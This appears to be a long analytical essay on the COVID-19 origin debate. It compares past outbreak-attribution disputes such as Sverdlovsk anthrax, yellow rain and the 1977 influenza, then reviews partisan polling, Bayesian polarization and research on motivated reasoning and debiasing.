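Erdman's accusations go further than the documents. He testified that CIA managers repeatedly altered or buried their analysts' conclusion that a leak was likely, and that Fauci had shaped the choice of outside experts. According to Reason, he also alleged that the agency illegally spied on his investigators. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". Erdman has commitments of his own, having co-founded Feds for Freedom, a group that emerged from the fight over vaccine mandates, according to Fox News' *CIA whistleblower points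 finger at intelligence leaders, Fauci for 'COVID cover-up'*. ODNI has referred whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation to the intelligence agencies' inspector general.

The most useful testimony here comes from people speaking against their own side. Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. U.S. Right to Know, which has spent years suing for records about a possible leak, judged that the press release went further than the documents appear to. The group's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes analysts weighing competing hypotheses. In March 2020, one analyst wanted "a very high threshold" for concluding that researchers had made the virus, but insisted that the possibility deserved a thorough investigation. U.S. Right to Know had strong reason to endorse Gabbard's account, so its reservations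 carry more weight than the CIA's dismissal or Gabbard's accusations.

Even someone who believes the worst about Fauci should be careful about what that implies for the origin. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a laboratory origin at 3 to 7 before considering the agencies. The agencies' leaning towards a natural origin then leads the reader to halve those odds to 3 to 14, a probability of 0.18. If the reader later decides that Fauci's influence made the agencies' judgements worthless, they should undo the halving, which returns the probability to 0.3. That is enough to change a vote on laboratory rules if the reader's threshold is 0.2. Going above 0.3 would require showing that Fauci was more likely to interfere if the virus had leaked than if it had not, but he had funded the Wuhan institute and had a reputation to protect in either case.

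## How earlier disputes over an outbreak's origin ended

Long before COVID-19, governments accused each other, withheld records and quoted rival scientists in disputes over the origins of outbreaks. Investigators have since settled several of those disputes, at least in part, so we can check who was right and what kind of evidence decided them.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People can catch it from infected animals or their meat, or by breathing in spores, but not from each other. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. By early 1980, American intelligence suspected an accident with a biological weapon. The Soviet government replied that the victims had caught the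 disease by eating meat from infected livestock.

The reply was believable because anthrax had existed among the region's livestock since before 1917. Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because the reports came mostly from Soviet doctors at second hand, and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, 79 of them with intestinal infections. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking to visit the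 city.

The collapse of the Soviet Union made that possible. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. The argument continued because the head of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee doubted the admission. Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk that June and again in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, a government list of the dead, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with families.

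*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the first week of April. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere, but had attended classes at an army base inside the strip from Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

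Tainted meat would not explain why the people who fell ill worked along a line that matched the wind, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Soviet account also required animals to have died before people did. Documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, before the wind turned, but the earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis of anthrax was on 5 April.

American analysts were right that there had been an accident, but because deaths continued for nearly two months, they wrongly assumed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues found that inhaled spores could explain all the deaths, since some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after exposure. The size of the release is still in dispute. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up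 to 10 kilograms. The size matters because a small quantity could have come from defensive research, which the treaty banning biological weapons allows. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying any accident, and said that sabotage had scored highest in his computer analysis of three explanations.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking villages and resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, a group of fungal poisons. The evidence consisted of refugees' accounts, samples of a yellow substance that they said had fallen like rain, and laboratory reports of trichothecenes. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos.

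*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how the case for an attack collapsed. Meselson and Robinson had led the criticism, but much of their evidence comes from government laboratories. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials answered that the attackers had added pollen deliberately, to keep the poison in victims' lungs. That would explain the pollen, but hardly anyone would have predicted pollen in a chemical weapon, so the finding still counted heavily against an attack.

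Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. The grains in one sample were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts went to Thailand and watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had traced an identical "yellow rain" to bees in 1977, after villagers took it for poison from aircraft. Western investigators did not learn of their article until 1983.

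The evidence of poison was no stronger. Nearly all the positive results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had previously handled large amounts of the same toxins and could have contaminated its samples. A US Army laboratory found none of the toxins in 251 samples. When a government field team interviewed refugees again, a man who had reported seeing an attack said that others had told him about it.

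The most thorough defence of the American charge is Katz and Singer's 2007 paper, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain*. Katz was a consultant to the State Department. They used 8,529 pages of declassified documents and scored each block of evidence for reliability and for how well it fitted three explanations. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that attackers had used a lethal chemical or toxin, which the paper could not identify. They also noted that bees cannot account for similar reports from Afghanistan, or for attacks that involved no aircraft.

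Part of the disagreement is about which testimony to trust. Katz and Singer prefer accounts from before 1983, because later refugees knew that being a victim brought advantages. Meselson and Robinson prefer the later interviews, because the questioners did not check accounts against each other until then. The two sides also disagree about the blood and urine tests. Katz and Singer report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every comparison sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an Army intelligence report in which 24 of 146 comparison subjects tested positive. Because the totals are identical, somebody may have confused the two groups, but the original samples no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests.

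The scores are not good evidence for the accusation, because several of the blocks draw on the same refugees' accounts and the average counts that testimony more than once. Katz and Singer tested their method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of a television crime drama. It gave the right answers, but they already knew those answers. The yellow samples were bee droppings, and the claim about fungal toxins has no reliable support. Someone may have used another chemical in one of these wars. The US government never withdrew the accusation.

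American intelligence was therefore right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about yellow rain. Meselson correctly rejected the yellow rain charge, but he was wrong about Sverdlovsk for several years. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the failure of the yellow rain charge strengthened his doubts about the same agencies' claims about anthrax.

### The influenza of 1977

An H1N1 influenza strain appeared in northeastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly affected people under about 20, who had never been exposed to H1N1 because it had disappeared in 1957. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza mutates quickly, so a virus that had spread among people or animals for 27 years would have changed much more. The obvious explanation is that somebody had kept the 1977 strain in a freezer.

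Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that a laboratory was responsible. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War, and the idea of a laboratory release became widely accepted only around 2009. A 2006 paper proposed that migrating birds carried the virus from Siberian lakes, but in 2008 critics showed that the strain found in the meltwater had come from a laboratory.

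How the 1977 virus left storage is still unknown. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers select for when they weaken a virus for a live vaccine. Interest in such vaccines had revived in 1976, after an outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) concluded in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* that the epidemic was probably not natural. They considered a vaccine trial or faulty vaccine development more plausible than a single laboratory accident, and also discussed a deliberate release.

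They wrote because opponents of gain-of-function research had been citing 1977 as proof that a laboratory accident can cause a global epidemic. They thought the alternatives made the case much less relevant to that debate. A virology.ws blog post, *1977 H1N1 influenza virus is not relevant to the gain of function debate*, drew the same conclusion. Furmanski replied in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* that the risks of vaccine development cannot be separated from those of basic gain-of-function research.

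The 1977 flu pandemic is good evidence that research can start a pandemic, because a vaccine trial that went wrong would be a research-related accident. But it tells us very little about the danger of giving viruses new properties, since the strain was an old one and its unusual trait, if researchers caused it, was a sign of weakening. Someone who cites 1977 in favour of banning such experiments needs a further argument.

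A virus genome that has hardly changed over decades can wrongly suggest a laboratory escape. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus nearly matched a 1963 strain that laboratories in the region used for tests, and many investigators blamed an escape. Massey (2024) still blames one in *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. But between 2000 and 2003 the same strain caused outbreaks far from any laboratory that worked with it, and it had been changing about ten times more slowly than usual. Dhawan and colleagues report that the researchers who had proposed a laboratory origin reconsidered because of this evidence, although they found no natural mechanism to explain such slow change.

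### SARS had two kinds of origin

The SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 began with animals. Within months of the first cases, investigators found almost the same virus in civets, small mammals sold for food at a live-animal market in Guangdong. By 2005, researchers had found related viruses in horseshoe bats.

After the SARS epidemic ended, Dhawan and colleagues count six cases in which researchers caught the virus in laboratories. In Singapore in August 2003, a student working on a different virus fell ill because SARS had contaminated the samples. That December, a scientist in Taiwan caught it after hurriedly cleaning up a leaking waste bag. Neither infected anyone else. In early 2004, four people at a Beijing institute caught the virus separately. One of them, a student who did not work with SARS, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others. This brought the number of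 cases linked to the institute to 11.

These laboratory accidents happened even though the SARS epidemic had a natural source. If SARS had first been noticed in Beijing in 2004, investigators could have correctly traced that outbreak to a laboratory and still known nothing about the civets.

### What decided each case

| Dispute | Early account and its supporters | Decisive evidence | Time taken | Still open |
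|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Tainted meat: Soviet government, some Western scientists | Map of victims, wind records, autopsies | 15 years | How much escaped |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Toxin attacks: US government | Pollen, bees seen in the field, failed repeat tests | About 3 years for the samples | Whether anyone used another chemical |
| Influenza, 1977 | No laboratory release: Chinese and Soviet virologists | Genetic match with strains from 1950 | About a year for the match, 30 for wide acceptance | Accident, vaccine trial or deliberate release |
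| SARS epidemic, 2002–2003 | Animal source, with little dispute | Infected market animals | Months | The exact route from bats |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | A nurse's hospital infection | Tracing of contacts back to the institute | Weeks | How the student caught it |

Motive would have been a poor guide to these cases. The Soviet Union was running a huge illegal weapons programme and had every reason to lie about it, both when it denied the Sverdlovsk accident and when it denied the toxin attacks, but only the first denial was false. Physical evidence could be used to distinguish the false denial from the true one because an escape of spores and a bad batch of meat leave victims in different places, and a manufactured poison looks different from bee droppings under a microscope.

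The evidence about COVID-19's origin is not as clear as this. Anthrax does not pass between people, so each victim in Sverdlovsk had been somewhere the spores reached. Someone with COVID-19 can infect others across a city before any doctor notices, so a map of patients shows where the virus spread as well as where it started. Unlike the 1977 virus, the COVID-19 virus does not match a stored strain in any published collection. Massey objects that outsiders cannot check this properly because they have no access to an important virus database. In Sverdlovsk, investigators got their evidence only after the fall of the government that had withheld it.

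### Why the record gives weak base rates

The table is a poor basis for prior odds. Research or weapons work caused two of the first three disputes, if we accept the usual view of 1977. Even if those three were a random sample, and every underlying frequency had been equally likely beforehand, two out of three would be compatible with any frequency from about 19% to 93%. If the 1977 virus turned out to have a natural origin, the count would fall to one.

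They are also far from a random sample. Williams, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that the smallest laboratory incidents go unnoticed, while the largest are hard to attribute because accusations are easy to make and those responsible have strong reasons to hide. The record therefore over-represents incidents of moderate severity, in relatively open countries, with pathogens that have no plausible natural source nearby. The Beijing student fits this pattern because SARS had stopped spreading among people when she fell ill. If she had caught it during the epidemic a year earlier, doctors would probably have counted her as an ordinary patient.

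Past cases can understate or overstate how often outbreaks begin in laboratories, depending on which cases are counted. Suppose 10 of 100 outbreaks began in laboratories. Investigators trace 45 of the 90 natural outbreaks but only 2 of the 10 laboratory ones, because laboratories hide their accidents. Laboratories then account for 2 of the 47 solved outbreaks, or about 4%, when the true share is 10%. Now suppose people argue publicly about 5 of the laboratory outbreaks and 5 of the natural ones, and a historian collects only these disputed cases. Laboratories account for half of that collection.

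Dhawan and colleagues looked for features common to laboratory outbreaks. They chose seven well-studied incidents from 70 reported ones and found between 13 and 19 warning signs in each, including unusual strains, odd geography and slow official communication. They found several of the same signs in COVID-19 but said that this does not establish its origin. However, they had no comparison group of natural outbreaks. China was also slow to report the natural SARS epidemic, so official delay, like official secrecy, is weak evidence of a laboratory origin.

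## How politics and prior commitments bend the judgement

Americans' opinions about the origin of COVID-19 differ widely by party. In May 2025, 81% of Republicans but only 40% of Democrats told the pollster YouGov that the virus definitely or probably came from a laboratory in China, according to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* Few of them can have studied the case maps or the genome, and some surely believe what suits their party. But different priors or trust in different sources could also produce a gap like this, even among people who reason well.

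### Priors, trust and wishful thinking

A careful listener who hears the CIA call a laboratory origin likely might, for example, multiply the odds of a laboratory origin by 3. The same listener would divide those odds by 3 if the CIA had called natural spillover likely instead.

| | Credence before | After "laboratory" | After "spillover" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who starts out doubtful | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
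| Ben, who starts undecided | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Carla, who distrusts the CIA | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| David, who hopes the laboratory is guilty | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Ann and Ben end far apart only because they began far apart. Carla thinks the CIA would say much the same whatever the truth, so she uses a ratio of only 1.2 in either direction. David uses 3 for the conclusion he likes and 1.2 for the one he dislikes. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. If he hears ten such statements, five on each side, his odds of a laboratory origin reach about 98 to 1, while Ben and Carla would still put the probability at 0.5.

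Ben and David seem equally fair after the first statement, and differ only when the same source reaches the opposite conclusion. Reacting differently to the two conclusions is not always a sign of bias. A confession from the Wuhan institute would deserve far more weight than its denial. It can also be reasonable to doubt a source because its conclusion is implausible, as when a thermometer reads 60°C in a living room. David's reasoning is faulty because his reason for discounting the source has nothing to do with the source itself or with earlier evidence.

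### Honest reasoners who move apart

The same evidence can drive two people further apart even when both follow the rules of probability exactly, as Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). Psychologists had long taken this divergence as a sign of irrationality. In the classic experiment, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side came away more convinced of its own view.

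Their example works equally well for an outbreak. Alice's credence in a laboratory origin is 0.8, and she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that most experts favour natural spillover. Bob's credence is 0.2, and he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that most experts favour a laboratory origin. Both think the experts probably disagree with them. They also agree that a new study has a 0.9 chance of supporting the truth if most experts are right, and that if most are wrong, the experts' bias offsets the facts and a study is equally likely to support either origin.

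Two studies appear, one for each origin. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if most experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so mixed results suggest that the experts are wrong. For Alice, the probability of the two studies is:

If the origin was a laboratory: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218

If it was natural: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her odds from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1 and her credence from 0.8 to 0.88. Bob's ratio is the same size in the opposite direction, so his credence falls from 0.2 to 0.12. They now disagree more than before, although they saw the same studies and neither made an error.

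The same study can honestly move two people in opposite directions only if something besides the origin affects the evidence and they disagree about it. If Alice and Bob differed only in their prior odds and agreed on how probable each study's results were under each origin, any study would move them in the same direction. Jern and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, using the kinds of problem in which divergence is possible. The two reasoners moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials, so honest divergence is unusual but not extremely rare. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned this way, only that the results cannot rule it out.

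They offer a similar explanation for a 1991 experiment by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Both groups became surer of their original views on whether nuclear power was safe. A supporter may expect breakdowns in any plant and judge it by whether the safeguards hold, while an opponent thinks a safe plant would not break down. People could read laboratory accidents in the same two ways. The student who caught SARS in a Singapore laboratory in 2003 infected nobody else. One reader could take this as proof that the danger is small, and another as proof that infections get past the precautions.

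Honest reasoners, however, should not expect in advance that new evidence will strengthen their view. Two studies in favour of natural spillover would have cut Alice's credence from 0.8 to 0.54, and two in favour of a laboratory would have raised it to 0.96. Weighting the three possible results by how probable she thinks each one is gives an average of 0.8, her starting credence. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the standard theory always requires the average to equal the starting credence, because a person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Someone who knows in advance that a Senate hearing will strengthen their view, whatever the witnesses say, breaks that rule.

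Dorst thinks people's opinions shift in predictable directions, so explanations like Alice and Bob's cannot account for all polarisation. But Dorst would change the standard theory rather than call those people irrational. For anyone who accepts that theory, a predictable shift is a better sign of bias than a large disagreement.

### What pollsters have found since 2020

The early national figures depend on what pollsters asked. MediaWell's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* reported a Pew Research Center survey of 8,914 adults in March 2020, in which 43% thought the virus had come about naturally and 29% thought it had been created in a laboratory. Two months later, 54% told YouGov that it had originated in a Chinese laboratory. YouGov's question also covers a natural virus that escaped, so the two results do not show that opinion jumped by 25 points. When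 YouGov repeated its question, agreement rose to 59% in 2021 and 66% in March 2023 (YouGov, 2023), but by May 2025 it had fallen to 57%.

Figures by party are scarcer. The best available figure for 2020 is second-hand. *Poll* (2021), from the conservative blog Hot Air, cites YouGov in putting belief on the left at 33% that year and 43% by the end of May 2021. Two polls cover June 2021. Morning Consult's *Nearly Half of the Public Backs Wuhan Lab Leak Theory* reports one, and The Week's *Poll* describes the other, by Politico and Harvard.

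| Date | Pollster | Republicans who favour a laboratory origin | Democrats who do | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2021 | Morning Consult | 70% | 32% | 38 |
| Late June 2021 | Politico–Harvard | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| March 2023 | YouGov | 85% | 53% | 32 |
| May 2025 | YouGov | 81% | 40% | 41 |

The two polls from June 2021 differ by 20 points among Democrats. The Politico–Harvard poll had 1,009 respondents and a margin of error of 3.8 points, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*. The margin within each party is larger, but chance would still rarely produce a 20-point difference within a few weeks. The wording, the answers on offer or the way each firm found its respondents must explain much of it. Whether a headline reports a partisan divide can therefore depend heavily on the pollster.

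In the two YouGov polls, which are easier to compare, the share who believed in a laboratory leak hardly moved among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 but fell by 13 points among Democrats. No new evidence about the virus explains that fall, and the CIA had meanwhile moved towards a laboratory origin. The political change was larger, because the Trump administration had taken office and adopted the leak as its official position a month before the 2025 poll. Democrats may have rejected the claim because the administration was now making it.

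That would be motivated reasoning if they simply disliked agreeing with Trump, but it could also be distrust, as in Carla's case. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. A Democrat who believed that a new president had politicized the agencies would have reason to give the CIA's statement less weight. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found the same partisan pattern in falling trust in federal health agencies and warned that such trust might come to depend largely on party.

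Distrust doesn't explain everything, though. In the 2025 poll, 60% of Republicans had little or no trust in what the government said about the virus's origin, although most of them agreed with it, so they must have got their belief elsewhere. Morning Consult found in 2021 that Republicans were twice as likely to have heard "a lot" about the laboratory hypothesis as about natural spillover. People who see different evidence can reach different conclusions even if they all judge it fairly.

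Trust in individuals has also shifted. In April 2020 about eight in ten Americans, with similar shares in both parties, trusted Anthony Fauci for reliable information about the pandemic. Two years later a quarter of Republicans did, according to polling by the health research organisation KFF cited in Political Wire's *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026). After he refused to answer senators' questions in July 2026, the share of all adults with confidence in him fell from 55% to 50%, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found. Most people evidently, and rightly, gave his silence little weight.

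Official statements can move opinion quickly. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023) reports that belief in a laboratory origin rose by 7 points to 51% in the week after newspapers reported that the Department of Energy favoured one, though the department had only low confidence in its conclusion. The rise may have been partly noise, because YouGov found about the same level of belief before and after the news.

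The most recent party figures, from 2026, concern a cover-up rather than the origin itself. Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) found that 78% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that American officials had helped to cover up China's role in the pandemic. A person could agree with that and still favour an animal origin, since China withheld records about the market too. The headline figures also don't show how sure people are. YouGov's, for example, combine "definitely true" with "probably true", so a respondent with a credence of 0.55 can count the same as one with 0.99.

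### An experiment on the story itself

*Narratives and opinion polarization* (Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly divided Americans into three groups in May 2020. One group read two news extracts blaming an accident in a Wuhan laboratory, another read two extracts on an origin in wildlife, and the third read nothing. The extracts drew on coverage by Fox News and CNN, with the broadcasters' names removed. Participants then divided 100 points among four possible causes of the pandemic. The experiment came close to an ideal design, but it varied the story. An ideal experiment would give everyone the same claim about a laboratory leak and vary only who endorsed it, perhaps Trump for some readers and a panel of virologists for others.

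People who had read nothing gave a laboratory accident a probability of 0.21. The laboratory story raised that to 0.33, and the wildlife story lowered it to 0.18. The laboratory story therefore shifted the odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.85 should, which is a lot for a report of unconfirmed evidence that many participants had probably met before. Hearing an old claim again should hardly change anyone's credence. The researchers questioned participants straight after the reading, so the effect may have faded within days, but a person who reads one side's coverage every week renews it each time.

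At the 0.2 threshold from the laboratory oversight example, the average reader of the wildlife story would choose light rules and the average reader of the laboratory story would choose strict ones, so a few paragraphs of news could decide the policy.

### Reading numbers through politics

Experiments on motivated reasoning test whether people misread evidence that has a correct answer. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of users improved against 84% of the others, but a reader who looked only at the largest number could conclude that it worked. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities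 where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For half of each group, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among the most numerate, those whose side the numbers supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the numbers contradicted. Among the less numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, to defend what their group believes.

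The finding that people read data selectively has held up better than the claim that skill makes this worse. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis in advance and did not reproduce the larger gap among the numerate. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans with a question about immigration and reproduced the basic effect, but found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether an earlier failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman had really repeated the experiment. On present evidence, being good at statistics does not protect a person from political bias or reliably worsen it.

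Both liberals and conservatives appear to be prone to partisan bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Ditto and colleagues, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment measured how much more favourably people judged information when it helped their side than when otherwise identical information did not. The average correlation between helping a person's side and being judged favourably was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. According to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined a 2022 experiment by Guay and Johnston, the original study also found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", the idea that conservatives are more biased.

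In *False Equivalence* (2019), their reply to Ditto and colleagues, Baron and Jost objected that the experiments do not measure bias properly, because people with different background beliefs have good reason to judge the same study differently. They also argued that an equal average across unlike experiments does not mean the two sides are equally biased.

The first of those objections applies to much of the field, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explained in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to read a study supporting a laboratory origin or the same study with the opposite result, and finds that Republicans rate the first version more highly and Democrats the second. Party, however, is not assigned at random, and Republicans and Democrats have read different things for years, so they hold different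 priors. A person with a credence of 0.9 in a laboratory origin should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it. The experiment would give the same result whether people were protecting their party or relying on what they already believed. To separate the two, a researcher would have to change people's motives without changing their beliefs, for instance by paying some of them for accuracy.

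The skin-cream design is less exposed to this problem, because the correct reading of a table does not depend on what the reader believes about guns. It is still somewhat exposed, because people may sensibly recheck their arithmetic when an answer seems implausible and stop when they get the answer they expected. The experiments leave little doubt that partisans judge identical evidence differently. How much of that difference comes from wishful thinking is unsettled, and it would be rash to assume that all of it does when judging other people's opinions about COVID-19.

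### When the outcome is frightening

People can misjudge a probability simply because the outcome is terrible, even when party loyalty plays no part. Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009) by giving participants the same information about how often an event would happen and varying how bad it would be. People judged an extremely bad event more likely than a fairly neutral one, provided that somebody could do something about it. The researchers' explanation is that people raise their estimates to be safe, because underestimating such a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

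Raising an estimate to be on the safe side may be sensible for one person acting alone, but it causes trouble when the estimate passes from one person to the next. Suppose an analyst believes the probability of a laboratory origin is 0.1 and reports 0.15 to be safe. An official who thinks the same way raises it by half, to 0.225. The estimate has now crossed a threshold of 0.2 with no new evidence. The losses used to set that threshold already allowed for the danger, so caution has been counted three times.

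A different error is to ignore the probability altogether. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is, and governments come under pressure to regulate accordingly. His evidence includes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk.

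| Risk | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payment rose roughly in line with the chance for money, but for the shock it rose by less than 50% when the risk was 99 times as great.

A voter with the same attitude to pandemics might pay as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths as to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance, though the first would save an average of 10 lives a year and the second 1,000. When nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, as with laboratory leaks, it is reasonable to give up on precise figures, but a hundredfold difference should matter even to someone who distrusts them.

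### Disliking the remedy

People's opinion of a policy can also affect whether they believe in the risk it addresses. Campbell and Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper of that name. They told Americans that scientists expected a certain rise in global temperature and then described a remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise that much. When it was free-market innovation, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. The pattern was reversed for the danger from violent burglars, which supporters of gun control judged less serious when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

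People may resist an explanation of COVID-19's origin because they dislike the policies it would support. A virologist may find a laboratory leak harder to believe because people would use it to justify a ban on experiments, and a trader in wild animals may find a spillover harder to believe because it threatens the trade. Among the wider public, beliefs about the origin are also linked to views on other policies. Antinyan and colleagues found that the laboratory story widened the gap between participants in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states on foreign trade and climate change, neither of which the stories mentioned. The gap grew by 0.22 points on trade and 0.33 on climate, on a five-point scale.

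The remedy people propose can be a legitimate clue to their motives. A listener may fairly discount a warning from people who have wanted to ban the activity for decades, but doing so should never leave the listener thinking the danger less likely than they did before hearing the warning.

A person who finds the remedy unacceptable can honestly say so, and require a higher probability before supporting it, without changing their estimate of that probability.

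### Checks against one's own bias

People rarely notice when politics or prior commitments bend their judgement. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 77% of adults said they relied on facts more than on values in thinking about climate change, a subject on which American parties have disagreed for decades. Resolving to be fair does not help much, so a useful check has to make a person do something specific.

**Swapping the sides** is the correction for bias with the best evidence. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with new instructions. Participants told to be as objective and unbiased as possible moved apart just as those given no instructions did. Others were told to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way had it produced the opposite result, and they did not polarise. For COVID-19, a reader could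 imagine that China had published everything about its laboratories and hidden the market records, or that a Democratic White House had put up the page declaring a laboratory leak. The same check works on political conduct. UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports partisan double standards when pollsters asked respondents about a president of their own party using federal agencies to investigate opponents.

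Writing down the prior odds first prevents a person from choosing them to fit the conclusion. The best evidence for this comes from medicine, where researchers must now register what they will measure before they run a large trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 published before 2000, when registration became compulsory, 17 found a benefit, but of 25 published afterwards only 2 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Nobody can now write down a prior for COVID-19 that is unaffected by the evidence, since everyone already knows what the virus looks like and where it appeared. Anyone can still do it for the next outbreak by recording today how often they expect new diseases to come from each possible origin.

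**Naming the evidence that would change one's mind** works only if the person also says what its absence would mean. Take someone with a credence of 0.3 in a laboratory origin who thinks that a thorough search of the farms that supplied Wuhan would have an even chance of finding the source, if there was one. Finding it would take the credence almost to zero. Not finding it should raise the credence to

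0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

A person who would celebrate the discovery but dismiss the failure is reasoning like David, and one who can think of no result that would lower their credence has not been weighing evidence. This check has less direct evidence behind it than swapping the sides, but it forces people to respect the rule that Alice's three possible results illustrated.

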